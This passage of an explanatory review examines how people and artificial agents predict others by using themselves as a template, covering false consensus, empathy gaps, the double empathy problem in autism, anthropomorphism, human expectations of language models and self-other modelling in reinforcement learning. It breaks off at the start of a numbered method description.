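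When people chose for themselves, ventral activity tracked how much they valued the options, and dorsal activity tracked how much their partner would have valued them, although the partner's preferences were irrelevant to the choice. When they chose for their partner, the two regions swapped roles. Activity varied along the ventral-to-dorsal axis according to whether the person was carrying out a choice or only modelling it. The researchers found no such gradient between self and other.

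These results suggest that the same region can evaluate options with one's own preferences or with someone else's. A person could therefore reuse their own decision process without their own tastes, a possibility the Intentions Game left open. The results also show that people's own preferences stay active while they choose for someone else, which makes leakage possible. They don't directly explain Mitchell and colleagues' findings, though, because the students only modelled the two strangers' opinions and didn't act on them.

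*Hierarchical systems in the default mode network* (Christian and Nastase, 2026) looked for patterns of brain activity common to thinking about oneself and others. In one condition, 28 people pressed a button when they noticed their own mind had wandered from their breathing. In another, they pressed it when they thought a person in a video had lost concentration. In the control conditions, they counted their own or the other person's breaths.

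The researchers trained a classifier to distinguish noticing one's own mind wandering from counting one's own breaths, then tested it on the conditions about the other person. It was right 54.7 per cent of the time using dorsal activity and 54.0 per cent using ventral activity, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Some of the activity pattern therefore carries over from self to other in both regions, but these accuracies are too close to chance to show that people understand other minds mainly through this shared activity.

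### Neurons that follow a partner's choice

Brain scans are too coarse to show whether the same neurons handle one's own choices and other people's. In *Primate Amygdala Neurons Simulate Decision Processes of Social Partners*, Grabenhorst, Báez-Mendoza and colleagues (2019) recorded from single neurons in the amygdalae of two monkeys. Each monkey sat across a touch screen from a partner, and they took turns choosing one picture from a pair. In each pair, one picture brought a full reward of juice 85 per cent of the time and the other 15 per cent, and the better picture sometimes changed without warning. Halfway through a session they swapped pictures, so a monkey that had watched its partner could choose better afterwards.

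Of 205 neurons, 127 responded according to a picture's value. Their responses were similar whether the monkey had learned the value from its own rewards or by watching its partner. A classifier trained on activity from the partner's turns could decode the values of the same pictures when the recorded monkey later chose between them.

The neurons that signalled choices were more specialised. Thirty-seven signalled which picture the recorded monkey was about to choose and 31 signalled which one the partner was about to choose, but only nine did both. Grabenhorst and colleagues call those that signalled the partner's choices *simulation neurons*, because their activity had features of a decision in progress before the partner moved. As the two pictures appeared one after the other, their values had opposite effects on the neurons' firing, as if the options were competing. The signal was stronger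 when one picture was clearly better, and in 22 neurons it changed from representing value to representing the coming choice. In sessions where the neurons signalled the partner's choices more accurately, the recorded monkey did better after the exchange.

Unlike mirror neurons, most of these cells did not signal both the monkey's own choices and its partner's. The monkeys seem to have used the same value information to decide and to predict, but in separate circuits. This separation makes a monkey less likely to act out a choice it is only predicting, but also makes it less clear that the monkey uses itself as a template. The prediction circuit could be a copy of the decision circuit, or it could have learned independently to turn values into predictions. In Grabenhorst and colleagues' computer model, the simulation neurons develop by learning to respond when neurons for a particular picture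 and neurons for the partner's turn are active together.

There is some evidence that the human amygdala is involved in predicting others' choices. *Decision-Making with Predictions of Others' Likely and Unlikely Choices* (Ma, Harasawa and colleagues, 2024) reports brain scans of 48 people whose rewards depended on what someone else would choose. Signals in the left amygdala reflected participants' predictions of that choice and appeared to influence regions involved in participants' own decisions.

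The monkey experiment could not separate the partner's preferences from the recorded monkey's own. The two animals had different histories of reward, and the neurons followed the partner's history on the partner's turns. But both animals wanted juice, and any given picture had the same chance of bringing it for either one. To find out whose preferences the simulation neurons use, researchers would need a partner with different tastes, such as one that likes a juice the recorded monkey dislikes.

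## When does assuming that others are like oneself make predictions better?

A monkey that likes juice can safely use its own tastes to predict what a partner that also likes juice will do. People often don't know whether a stranger shares their tastes, and many psychologists have regarded the habit of assuming shared tastes as a bias. Whether this habit makes predictions better or worse depends on how alike people are and on what else the predictor knows.

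### Who would wear the sign?

In *The "False Consensus Effect"*, Ross, Greene and House (1977) asked 80 Stanford undergraduates to walk around campus for half an hour wearing a sandwich board that read either "Eat at Joe's" or "Repent". Students could refuse and still get their course credit. Each student decided in private and then estimated how many others would agree. The average estimate was 62.2 per cent among students who agreed and 33.0 per cent among those who refused.

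This difference is called the *false consensus effect*. People who make a choice give a higher estimate of how common it is than people who make the opposite choice do. Because the effect is relative, a tightrope walker may know that hardly anyone else would cross between two skyscrapers and still think it a little less unusual than other people do. Ross and colleagues found the same pattern among 104 students who only imagined the request, and in 32 of 34 questions about people's traits, habits and expectations. *False Consensus Effect*, by Zubrod, Berkessel and Kolozsvári, describes a 1985 meta-analysis of 115 tests that found a moderate effect.

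Sixty per cent of the students agreed to wear the sign. On average, those who agreed estimated this share closely, while those who refused put it 27 points too low. But a wrong estimate may still be reasonable, given what the person knew.

### A sample of one

In *A message from psychologists to economists*, Dawes (1999) restates a defence of the students that he first made in 1989. Suppose two people each draw one chip from a bag of blue and red chips in unknown proportions, and one draws blue and the other red. They should give different estimates of the share of blue chips, because if the first draw gave no information about the bag, neither would the second or the hundred-thousandth. A student's own decision about the sign is likewise a sample of one from Stanford students.

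Dawes argues that a student's own choice is no less informative about Stanford students than a previous participant's choice, despite the objection that people don't draw themselves at random. The argument also applies to large groups, although some of his colleagues accepted it only for small ones, where one person's answer makes up a good part of the total. A chip drawn from a bag is informative because of what it suggests about the other chips, however many there are.

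How far should one observation move an estimate? If every possible share of blue chips is equally likely beforehand, and $k$ of $n$ draws are blue, the expected share is

$$\frac{k+1}{n+2}.$$

One blue chip therefore raises the estimate from 1/2 to 2/3, and one red chip lowers it to 1/3. These figures are close to the students' 62 and 33 per cent.

The match is partly luck, since few students can have thought that 2 per cent wearing the sign was as likely as 50 per cent. Students who know more about what others chose should adjust their estimates less in response to their own choice. A student who had already seen four others agree and four refuse should estimate that 6/11 of students would agree after agreeing, and 5/11 after refusing, a gap of only 9 points. The defence is therefore strongest for unfamiliar situations. Vanberg's *A short note on the rationality of the false consensus effect*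 makes a similar argument with a formal model and predicts that the effect should disappear when people face the same choice repeatedly and learn what others did.

There is also evidence that projecting makes people's predictions more accurate. In a study Dawes describes, Oregon students guessed how most Berkeley students had answered items from a personality questionnaire. A guess tended to be accurate when it matched the guesser's own answer, and was no better than chance when it differed.

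In *Perceived Consensus and Predictive Accuracy*, Hoch (1987) asked each participant to predict the attitudes of the average married American consumer, their average fellow graduate student or their own spouse. Participants already expected a good deal of agreement, but 65 per cent would have been more accurate if they had given their own attitudes even more weight. The proportion who gave their own attitudes too much weight was 63 per cent when the target was consumers, 16 per cent when it was fellow students and 24 per cent when it was spouses.

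### Too much weight on oneself, or too little on others?

If people treated their own choice as just one observation, they would give a stranger's choice equal weight. Krueger and Clement (1994), in *The Truly False Consensus Effect*, tested this with 97 students and the statement "Criticism or scolding hurts me terribly". Each student agreed or disagreed, learned the answer of another student supposedly picked at random, and estimated how many people would agree. The last column shows what the formula above gives for a sample of two.

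| Own answer | Other student's answer | Average estimate | Formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agree | Agree | 71% | 75% |
| Agree | Disagree | 59% | 50% |
| Disagree | Agree | 47% | 50% |
| Disagree | Disagree | 40% | 25% |

A student's own answer moved the estimate by 21.2 points, and the other student's answer moved it by 9.5. According to the formula, each should have moved it by 25. By this measure, students used their own answer about as much as they should have and the other student's much less than that. If the starting range were narrower, the correct shift would be smaller and 21.2 points could be too much, but no starting range would justify such a large difference between the two shifts.

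A third experiment shows overweighting more directly. Krueger and Clement described the sandwich-board study to 222 students and asked them to imagine meeting participants by chance, first one, then three, then 20, all of whom had agreed to wear the sign. Before these imagined meetings, students who would have agreed themselves gave estimates of agreement 19.8 points higher than those who would have refused. After 20 meetings the gap was still 14.9 points, although the student's own answer should by then have made a difference of less than five points.

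Perhaps the two groups were not imagining the same event. A student who pictured jeering crowds would refuse and expect others to refuse, while one who pictured a pleasant stroll would do neither. *Differential construal and the false consensus effect* supports this explanation. In its second study, the effect was larger when people answered a general version of a question than a specific one, which left less room for interpretation. On this account, some of the error comes from wrongly assuming that others see the situation the same way, even though people may be right that others would respond as they do to the same situation.

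People find it hard to stop projecting. In another of Krueger and Clement's experiments, 122 students estimated how many people would agree with each of 40 statements. Warning them about the bias did not reduce it, and neither did showing them the true figure after each estimate. This doesn't refute Vanberg's prediction, because each true figure concerned a statement they had already judged. Projection also accounted for most of the little accuracy the students had. Their estimates correlated with the true figures at 0.07, and the correlation fell to 0.01 once the researchers controlled for the students' own answers.

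### How similar is similar enough?

A simple calculation shows when copying oneself pays. Take some quantity on which people differ, such as the detour they would accept to avoid a puddle, and suppose that $A$ knows the average. Let $z_A$ and $z_B$ be the amounts by which $A$ and $B$ differ from it. Both have variance $\sigma^2$, and the correlation between them is $r$. If $A$ predicts $B$ by multiplying $z_A$ by a weight $w$, the expected squared error is

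$$E\left[(z_B - w z_A)^2\right] = \sigma^2\,(1 - 2wr + w^2).$$

Copying oneself ($w = 1$) gives an error of $2(1-r)$ in units of the variance, and guessing the average ($w = 0$) gives an error of 1. The error is smallest at $w = r$, where it is $1 - r^2$.

| Correlation $r$ | Copy oneself | Guess the average | Weight oneself by $r$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.60 | 1.00 | 0.96 |
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.75 |
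| 0.8 | 0.40 | 1.00 | 0.36 |

Copying oneself beats using the average only when the correlation $r$ is above 1/2. Below that, the differences between the two people add more error than their resemblance removes. But a predictor can also combine the two, and any weight on oneself between 0 and $2r$ does better than the average alone. Even with a correlation of 0.2, it helps to move a little way from the average towards oneself.

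If $B$ is a random stranger from a population whose average $A$ knows, $r$ is zero, and $A$'s own peculiarities do not help $A$ predict $B$. $r$ is positive only if $A$ and $B$ share something that sets them both apart from the average, as spouses or colleagues may.

The calculation changes if $A$ doesn't know the average. Let $\tau^2$ be the variance of the error in $A$'s best guess about it. Guessing the average now costs $\sigma^2 + \tau^2$. Copying still costs $2(1-r)\sigma^2$, because the unknown average affects $A$ and $B$ equally and drops out of the difference between them. Copying therefore wins when

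$$\tau^2 > (1 - 2r)\,\sigma^2.$$

Even with a complete stranger ($r = 0$), assuming that they are like oneself makes predictions better if one's uncertainty about the average person is greater than the variation between people. Vanberg gives the example of an unfamiliar food. Someone tasting it for the first time may have little other evidence about how it tastes to people, and if they find it revoltingly bitter, most others probably will too.

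The best weight on oneself is now

$$w^* = \frac{\tau^2 + r\sigma^2}{\tau^2 + \sigma^2}.$$

Dawes's argument is a special case. For a yes-or-no choice where every share is equally likely, $\tau^2$ is 1/12, the average $\sigma^2$ is 1/6 and $r$ is zero, so the best weight is 1/3. Moving a third of the way from 1/2 to 1 gives 2/3, the same answer as in the chips example.

The threshold of 1/2 applies to squared errors. A predictor who answers yes or no, and scores a point for each correct answer, can gain from copying at lower correlations. In Dawes's case, copying oneself is right two times out of three and tossing a coin one time out of two. But if the predictor knows that 70 per cent of people choose yes, always answering "yes" is right 70 per cent of the time, while copying oneself is right only 58 per cent of the time on average ($0.7^2 + 0.3^2$).

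Hoch's results fit this analysis reasonably well. Graduate students presumably have more in common with their classmates and spouses than with the average married consumer, and the consumer was the target onto which most of them projected too much. They seem not to have given their own answers sufficiently less weight when the target was less like them. Similarly, Krueger and Clement found that students whose answers were typical of the population projected no more than students whose answers were unusual.

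*Mind or Message?* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that varied similarity while keeping everything else the same, though its subjects were language models. Pairs of models negotiated over five issues, and each model had a private table showing how many points each issue was worth to it. Another model, with its own points table, then read the transcript and named the issue that mattered most to one of the negotiators. It was right 66.6 per cent of the time when its table matched that negotiator's and 51.6 per cent when its table was the inverse, even though the transcripts were identical. Guessing would be right 20 per cent of the time. An evaluator who tested such a reader only on negotiators with the same interests would overrate its understanding of them.

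### Knowing what the other person doesn't

So far the question has been how much to rely on one's own response, assuming one has worked out how one would respond in the other person's situation. Leakage causes errors in working this out, however alike the two people are.

Epley, Keysar and colleagues (2004) demonstrated one kind of leakage, the curse of knowledge, in *Perspective Taking as Egocentric Anchoring and Adjustment*. They gave 61 students in Vancouver a cup of Coke and a cup of Pepsi and told them which was which. The students then estimated how many people could tell the drinks apart without being told. The 30 students who had no money at stake estimated 64.8 per cent on average. When the researchers gave 32 other people the drinks unlabelled, half identified them correctly, as expected from guessing.

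About four in five of the informed students believed they could taste the difference. Knowing the names had probably helped to create that experience, so it was poor evidence about other people. The students adjusted somewhat for this, or their estimates would have been even higher. The researchers had offered the other 31 students a chance of a 50-dollar gift certificate for the most accurate estimate. Those students adjusted more, and their estimates averaged 54.4 per cent.

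### Adjusting too little

Epley and colleagues explain such errors by *anchoring and adjustment*. People start from their own view, move away from it in steps, and stop at the first estimate that seems plausible. Suppose a student thinks anything from 45 to 65 per cent is plausible for the cola test. Starting from "everyone can taste it", the student will stop at 65, the end of the range nearest to their own experience. Paying the student for accuracy would give them a reason to adjust further.

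If adjustment takes time, hurrying people should make them more self-centred. The researchers tested this with 96 students in Chicago, who listened to ambiguous messages on an answering machine. In one, a man called Tom tells a friend that you have to see a certain comedian to believe how hilarious he is. The students knew whether Tom had loved or hated the show, but the friend did not. The students judged whether the friend would take the message as sarcastic.

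Students who had only three seconds to answer expected the friend to hear sarcasm in 66 per cent of messages when they knew that Tom's experience had been bad, and in 28 per cent when they knew it had been good. Among students who could take their time, the figures were 50 and 45 per cent, a difference that could have been due to chance. The hurried students also took longer to give an answer that contradicted their own understanding of the message (1,013 milliseconds) than one that agreed with it (820 milliseconds).

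These results show that setting aside one's own knowledge takes time, but they show the steps less clearly. Each answer was a yes or a no, so an average of 66 per cent could mean that every student adjusted partly, or that some adjusted fully and others not at all. Epley and colleagues expect people to use this method less with close friends, whose views they already know, and with groups so different that their own view seems irrelevant.

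### Predicting hunger on a full stomach

People can project their own feelings and wants onto others, as well as their knowledge. An *empathy gap* is the failure to appreciate how differently people behave in a bodily or emotional state that the predictor doesn't share. In 2003 Leaf Van Boven and George Loewenstein asked people at a gym to imagine hikers lost without food or water, and to say whether hunger or thirst would trouble the hikers more. About nine in ten of those who had just exercised chose thirst, compared with about six in ten of those who had not yet started. Both groups imagined the same situation and differed only in their own thirst.

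Van Boven, Loewenstein and Dunning (2005), in *The illusion of courage in social predictions*, propose that to predict how someone in a different emotional situation will act, people first predict what they themselves would do in it, then adjust for differences between themselves and the other person. An empathy gap distorts the first judgement. Someone who has just eaten can know that a hiker is hungry, but still has to imagine that hunger while full. They would also misjudge how they themselves would act when hungry, so being otherwise similar to the hiker would not correct the error. In two experiments, people underestimated how much the fear of embarrassment affects others.

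Owning something has a similar effect. *Egocentric empathy gaps in social interaction and exchange* (Dunning, Van Boven and Loewenstein, 2001) describes how people value a thing more simply because they own it, and how people who don't own it fail to allow for this. A buyer may then offer too little and blame the seller's greed when the offer is refused. If the buyer later sold a similar object, they could feel just as the seller did.

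### Does it help to try to see things from the other side?

In a survey for *Perspective Mistaking* by Eyal, Steffel and Epley (2018), 336 people read about tests of how well someone can judge another person's feelings or preferences. About two thirds expected that people told to put themselves in the other person's place would score higher than people given no such instruction.

In the first 15 experiments, participants judged strangers' emotions from faces, eyes or postures, or tried to tell real smiles from fake ones or detect lies. Those who were instructed to imagine being the other person reported trying harder to take that person's perspective, but their accuracy was on average 0.26 standard deviations lower than that of participants without the instruction (95 per cent interval 0.12 to 0.40). With a difference of that size, about 60 per cent of people without the instruction would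 score above the average of those who had it.

The loss did not appear consistently across experiments. In three runs of the test with smiles, the instruction made people significantly worse once and significantly better once. Most of these tests showed only a face or a body and didn't explain what had happened to the person, so participants had little basis for imagining themselves in that person's place. In nine further experiments, participants had more information because they predicted the preferences or opinions of friends, partners, spouses or people they had just talked to. Eyal and colleagues again found no consistent benefit. People who weren't given the instruction were also free to imagine themselves in the other's place, so the experiments test the advice and not the self-as-template method itself.

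The instruction did reduce egocentric bias, which *Perspective Mistaking* distinguishes from inaccuracy. It lowered the weight $w$ that people put on themselves. This makes predictions more accurate for someone whose weight is too high and less accurate for someone whose weight is already too low, as it was for most of the people in Hoch's study who predicted their spouse. Researchers have often chosen topics on which the two sides are known to disagree, such as the price of an object that one person is buying from another. On such topics, any move away from one's own view improves the score, even for someone who has learned nothing about the other side.

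People who rely less on themselves as a guide must also rely more on something else, which may be less accurate. Hoch found that even people who overestimated how much others agreed with them could often have predicted better by relying more on their own attitudes, because they had trouble identifying other useful information and using it consistently. According to *Why it is so hard to predict our partner's product preferences*, people who received feedback about a partner's attitudes to particular products took it in and changed how much they projected, but did not use what they had learned about those products. Knowing the partner well could even make their predictions worse.

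In their last experiment, Eyal and colleagues compared imagining another person's perspective with finding it out through conversation. Only conversation made people more accurate.

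## What happens when the two minds differ in kind?

Conversation may correct a wrong guess about a spouse's taste in films. It helps less when two people differ in how they move, show feelings and talk, and it can't help someone predict a dog. In such cases $\theta_A$ and $\theta_B$ differ widely and permanently, so $A$ can know everything about $B$'s situation and still predict $B$ badly. Researchers have studied this kind of mapping mismatch most closely in autism, a developmental condition that involves differences in social communication and often a strong preference for sameness.

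### A fault in the observer?

Autistic people often do worse than others on tests of reading other people's minds, and for a long time researchers looked for the cause in the autistic person. According to the *broken-mirror hypothesis*, an explanation based on mirror neurons, an autistic observer's brain fails to turn an observed action into the motor codes for performing it, so the observer can't work back from those codes to the state of mind behind the action. *Intact imitation of emotional facial actions in autism spectrum conditions* explains that researchers also took signs of a faulty mirror system in autism as evidence that non-autistic people need theirs to understand others.

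The hypothesis became prominent in the early 2000s and led to therapies that trained autistic children to imitate. *Anti-ableism and scientific accuracy in autism research* (Bottema-Beutel, Kapp and colleagues, 2023) recounts the objections of the psychologist Morton Ann Gernsbacher, one of its co-authors. She argued that many findings of weak mirror activity in autistic people did not replicate consistently, and that the therapies had little evidence to support them. Poor imitation was also ambiguous, she argued, because a child can fail to copy an action for many reasons. More recently, *Children with autistic spectrum disorder can imagine actions* (Galli, Dusi and colleagues, 2025) based its conclusion on tests of this related ability in 18 autistic children.

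Yates and Hobson (2020), in *Continuing to look in the mirror*, reviewed the brain research and found too little support for the original hypothesis. They prefer to combine two later models. One separates automatic mimicry from copying a goal and attributes the difference only to mimicry. The other attributes it to the systems that control when the mirror system responds.

### A failure on both sides

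Mapping mismatch can make two observers misread each other even when each has an accurate model of itself. If $A$ predicts $B$ with $A$'s own mapping, the mismatch is $f(x;\theta_B)-f(x;\theta_A)$. If $B$ predicts $A$ in the same way, the mismatch is $f(x;\theta_A)-f(x;\theta_B)$, which is equally large.

In 2012 the sociologist Damian Milton, who is autistic, made a similar argument from his own experience and that of others. He called it the *double empathy problem*. *The social self* quotes a later definition of the problem as "a breakdown in mutual understanding (that can happen between any two people)", which is more likely between people of very different dispositions. Non-autistic people had designed most of the tests, so the tests could only show autistic people failing to understand non-autistic people.

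Edey, Cook and colleagues (2016), in *Interaction Takes Two*, tested how well autistic and non-autistic adults interpret each other's animations. They adapted a standard test in which viewers interpret a designer's film of two triangles that seem to tease or coax each other. In their version, autistic and non-autistic adults made the films by using magnets to move cardboard triangles over a table. Each film had to show coaxing, mocking, seducing or surprising. Months later, 24 non-autistic and 22 autistic adults watched 48 of the films, half from each group, and rated from 1 to 50 how strongly each film showed each of the four actions. A film's score was its rating for the intended action minus the average of its ratings for the other three.

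Non-autistic viewers scored about 2.9 points higher on films by non-autistic people than on films by autistic people, a difference of 0.66 standard deviations. Autistic viewers did about equally well with both. This contrast between the two groups of viewers only just reached significance (p = 0.048).

The films by autistic people had more *jerk*, meaning the triangles' acceleration changed more abruptly. In a follow-up, other non-autistic people understood both groups' spoken plans for their films equally well, so the difficulty probably lay in the movements rather than in unusual ideas about what mocking is.

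### Why autistic people may not read each other better

Autistic viewers did not do best with films by autistic people, which suggests that mismatch is not the whole problem. *Do you feel me?* describes a similar result with photographs, in which autistic observers were as poor as non-autistic observers at recognising autistic people's expressions.

But two people can belong to the same group without being alike. Suppose one number describes how a person moves to show mockery. It has variance $v_1$ among non-autistic people and $v_2$ among autistic people, and the two averages differ by $d$. For an observer who simply copies themselves, the expected squared error is $2v_1$ between two non-autistic people, $2v_2$ between two autistic people and $v_1+v_2+d^2$ in a mixed pair. With the invented values $v_1=1$, $v_2=2$ and $d=1$, the errors are:

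| Observer | Predicting a non-autistic person | Predicting an autistic person |
|---|---|---|
| Non-autistic | 2 | 4 |
| Autistic | 4 | 4 |

The example produces the pattern Edey and colleagues found, even though everyone in it uses themselves as a template. Autistic observers do better with other autistic people only if $d^2$ is larger than $v_2-v_1$.

*A cross-cultural examination of bi-directional mentalising in autistic and non-autistic adults* (Schuster, Okamoto and colleagues, 2025) found some evidence of this wider spread in a version of the experiment with 49 adults in the UK and 48 in Japan. The autistic participants' movements were no jerkier on average than other people's, but in the UK they varied more from person to person. Non-autistic people in the UK again had more trouble with animations by autistic people, although this result was clear only when the researchers included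 plain actions such as following and dancing, which suggests a difficulty in reading movement in general.

UK viewers also interpreted an animation better when its jerk was close to that of their own animation of the same word. This held for both autistic and non-autistic viewers. It is some evidence against the broken-mirror hypothesis, because autistic viewers also seem to have used their own movements as a guide.

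None of these differences appeared in Japan. Schuster and colleagues suggest that people there may express less of what they feel through movement, so that viewers rely on other cues. The autistic participants may also have imitated the way they thought non-autistic people would move.

Tastes seem to vary more among autistic people too. *Unpredictable preferences, not flawed learning, drive social misunderstandings in autism* (Dolan, 2026) describes a study by Shannon Cahalan and colleagues in which people guessed how much a teenager liked things such as sushi or roller skates, and saw the true rating after each guess. Both the 191 non-autistic adults and the 202 autistic teenagers made larger errors about autistic teenagers than about non-autistic ones.

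An autistic observer who assumed that others shared their tastes would do this if the groups had the same average, with errors of 3 and 4 in the example above. An observer who ignored their own tastes and guessed each group's average would also do this, with errors of 1 and 2. People with unusual tastes are harder to predict by any method. Cahalan's models suggested that the autistic teenagers drew on feedback and general knowledge of autistic people's tastes, rather than relying only on their own likes.

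### Passing on a story

The best-known evidence for double empathy came from a version of Chinese whispers. Crompton, Ropar and colleagues, in *Autistic peer-to-peer information transfer is highly effective* (2020), had 72 people pass a story from person to person in chains. Chains of autistic people preserved as much of the story as chains of non-autistic people, but chains that alternated between the two lost details faster.

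Crompton, Foster and colleagues (2025), in *Information transfer within and between autistic and non-autistic people*, repeated the experiment with 311 people at three sites. They fixed their hypotheses in advance and had chains of six people pass on a fictional story and a factual one. The amount of information passed on did not differ significantly between autistic, non-autistic and mixed chains for either story. The data for the fictional story were about eight times as likely under a model that ignored the type of chain as under one that included it, and the data for the factual story were 125 times as likely. The one unpredicted difference was that autistic chains lost information from the fictional story slightly faster than non-autistic chains (p = 0.042).

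The larger study did not reproduce the breakdown in mixed chains that had supported double empathy. It also gave little support to the idea that autistic people are poor at passing information to one another. Crompton and colleagues think their more varied sample may have hidden an effect of matching. Retelling a story is also a weak test of the self-as-template hypothesis, because the speaker hardly has to predict what the listener will do.

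People also rated how well they had got on with their partners. Storytellers gave higher ratings in non-autistic chains than in mixed or autistic ones. Listeners also gave higher ratings in non-autistic chains than in mixed ones, but their ratings did not differ significantly between non-autistic and autistic chains (p = 0.06).

Two newer studies asked viewers to infer what people on film had been thinking or feeling, and compared the answers with those people's own reports. In *Inferring Thoughts by and of Individuals With and Without Autism* (2026), 106 adults guessed the thoughts of people who were getting to know each other. Autistic viewers were no better at guessing autistic people's thoughts and were less accurate overall, which fits the older view better than Milton's. In *Nuances of Double Empathy in Autistic and Non-Autistic People* (Rum, Feldman and colleagues, 2026), 235 people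 rated storytellers' emotions. Neither the viewer's diagnosis nor the storyteller's made a significant difference to accuracy. Autistic viewers may have done relatively better with autistic storytellers, but the effect was very small (0.13 standard deviations, p = 0.059).

Lucy Livingston and colleagues argue in *The double empathy problem* (2025) that the theory itself is poorly defined, that researchers confuse it with many other ideas, and that nobody should apply it in practice until that changes. Cahalan's study illustrates the complaint. In the preprint, *Rethinking the double empathy problem*, the researchers wrote that their results contradicted the theory with respect to social learning. In *GW Study Provides New Insights into How Autistic and Non-Autistic People Learn* (2026), George Washington University then announced the published paper as new evidence for the theory.

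*In defense of the double empathy problem hypothesis* (Bollen and van Grunsven, 2025) replies that autism research urgently needs an alternative to its mainstream. The evidence so far suggests Milton was right that non-autistic people can misread autistic people, as well as the reverse, at least in some tasks and some cultures. There is much less support for the further claim that autistic people read one another better.

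### Guilty dogs and smiling monkeys

People misread animals too, and an animal can't correct them. Many dog owners think their dog looks guilty after doing something forbidden, because it lowers its head, flattens its ears and avoids their eyes. A person who behaved like that would probably know they had done wrong.

In 2009 Alexandra Horowitz tested whether dogs look guilty because they have misbehaved. Each of 14 owners told their dog not to eat a treat and then left the room. Horowitz varied whether the dog got to eat the treat and what the owner believed had happened, so some owners scolded dogs that had obeyed. The dogs looked no guiltier when they had eaten the treat than when they hadn't. They looked guiltier when their owners scolded them, and scolding had a stronger effect on the obedient dogs. In 2015 Ljerka Ostojić and colleagues found that owners did no better than chance at telling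 from a dog's greeting whether it had eaten forbidden food.

The owners saw the dog's behaviour accurately, but they mistakenly explained it by asking what would make a person look like that. This is the self-as-template method in reverse, with human parameters in place of the dog's. Owners rarely notice the error in ordinary life because they mostly scold a dog when they have found a chewed shoe, so the look appears just when they expect it.

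People can make a similar mistake about a monkey's bared teeth. In several species of macaque, silently baring the teeth signals submission or fear, but to a person it can look like a smile. Laëtitia Maréchal and colleagues reported in 2017 that people with no experience of Barbary macaques struggled to do better than chance at recognising friendly, aggressive and distressed faces, even after looking at example pictures. People who had worked with the monkeys did better.

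Yet avoiding human terms can make animals harder to predict. In 1946 the psychologist Donald Hebb described a two-year attempt at a chimpanzee laboratory to record the animals' temperaments without using such terms. It produced an almost endless list of separate acts with no visible order. When the staff described a chimpanzee in terms of human emotions and attitudes, a newcomer could quickly learn to handle it safely.

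Gordon Burghardt, who studies animal behaviour, recommends *critical anthropomorphism*, in which a researcher imagines being the animal, taking into account what is known about its senses and way of life, and uses the result as a hypothesis to test. Hognose snakes, for example, play dead when a predator threatens them. A person playing dead would want to know whether the predator was still watching. Burghardt and Harry Greene reported in 1988 that young snakes took longer to recover when a person stared at them than when the person looked away. This doesn't show that the snakes were thinking about being watched, but few people would have tried the experiment without imagining themselves in the snake's place.

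### What people expect of a language model

A language model answers in human language, so people readily expect it to have the same combinations of abilities as a person. The template here is people in general rather than oneself, since someone who can't do calculus still expects anyone who can to manage simple arithmetic. In the earlier notation, the user replaces $\theta_B$ with the parameters of a typical human.

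Keyon Vafa, Ashesh Rambachan and Sendhil Mullainathan studied such expectations in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (2024). Participants learned whether a person or a model had answered one question correctly, then judged whether the same person or model would answer another correctly. The researchers collected about 19,000 judgements across 79 kinds of task. People generalised in consistent ways that a computer could predict, but they were much better at predicting how people would do than how models would. When mistakes had serious consequences, more capable models could do worse than weaker ones on the questions people chose to give them.

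Suppose, for example, that a user gains 1 point for a right answer and loses 9 for a wrong one, so a model is worth using only if it is right more than 90 per cent of the time. A strong model solves a hard physics problem, and the user becomes 95 per cent sure that it can also do a routine sum. But it gets such sums right only 80 per cent of the time, so the user loses an average of 1 point per sum ($0.8 - 0.2 \times 9 = -1$). If a weaker model fails the physics problem, the user doesn't trust it with the sum and loses no points.

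*Human Learning about AI*, by Bnaya Dreyfuss and Raphaël Raux, found that people assume tasks that are hard for humans are also hard for a model, so they conclude too much from its failure on a task that is easy for people or its success on one that is hard. Lexin Zhou and colleagues reported in *Nature* in 2024 that larger models with more training in following instructions gave more correct answers, but also declined less often to answer and gave plausible but wrong answers much more often. Even on the easiest tasks, users could not rely on them completely. In 2025 Mark Steyvers and colleagues found that longer explanations made users more confident in a model's answers even when the answers were no more accurate.

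These experiments used models from 2024 or earlier, and newer models no longer make many of the same mistakes. Vafa and colleagues expected that people's generalisations might change as well and recommended measuring them repeatedly.

### Do observers notice the mismatch?

Feeling that one has understood someone is not a reliable sign of having done so. In Rum and colleagues' experiment, non-autistic viewers reported feeling 0.67 standard deviations more empathy than autistic viewers did, though they were no more accurate. Crompton and colleagues mention earlier research in which non-autistic people believed they had been helpful to autistic people, though their behaviour showed no sign of it. However, viewers in the study of inferred thoughts rated autistic people as harder to read, so they may have sensed that their usual method was not working.

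An observer cannot tell from an error alone what went wrong, even when the error is obvious. A user who sees a model fail an easy sum may conclude that it is bad at mathematics, as they would if a person had failed it. The user has lowered their opinion of the model but kept the human template. To discard the template, they would have to consider that abilities that occur together in a person might not occur together in the model. Similarly, a dog owner who learned that the dog had not eaten the treat might still suppose that it felt guilty, but about something else.

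Feedback about the particular individual seems to help most. With it, the adults in Cahalan's study steadily improved at predicting autistic teenagers, even though they didn't know the teenagers were autistic. A description in advance may also lead people to set their own responses aside, which is one possible reason why participants in the gambling experiment showed no detectable bias when they predicted the risk-seeking character. Knowing only a diagnosis may help less. In Crompton and colleagues' larger study, people who knew whether their partners were autistic got on slightly better with them, but knowing had a negligible effect on how much of the story they passed on.

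## Do artificial agents predict others better by using their own policy?

It is easier to tell why a prediction failed with an artificial agent than with a person, because a designer can build the agent to predict either from its own policy or from rules about others. When a dog owner misreads a dog, it is hard to tell whether the mistake came from the owner's own responses or from a false rule about dogs. The designer can also make two agents alike in body, training and goals, then change one of those three factors and see whether prediction suffers. The simulated reaching experiments did this by pairing an observer that moved in straight lines with an actor that moved in spirals.

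Most of the later experiments use *reinforcement learning*, in which an agent learns by trial and error which actions bring reward. It learns a *policy*, an input-output mapping that gives the probability of each action in each situation. When a neural network computes the policy, the policy's parameters, $\theta$, are the network's adjustable weights.

### Finding a partner's goal with one's own network

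An early test came from Raileanu, Denton and colleagues (2018), in *Modeling Others using Oneself in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*. Two agents play a game in which each has a goal that the other can't see. Agent $A$'s network takes in the state of the game $s$, $A$'s own goal $z_A$ and a guess at $B$'s goal, $\hat z_B$. $A$ uses the same network, with the same weights, in two ways:

$$\text{to act: } f(s_A,\ z_A,\ \hat z_B;\ \theta_A) \qquad\qquad \text{to infer: } f(s_B,\ \hat z_B,\ z_A;\ \theta_A).$$

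The method, called Self Other-Modeling, works like this:

1. At the start of a game, $A$ treats all of $B$'s possible goals as equally likely.
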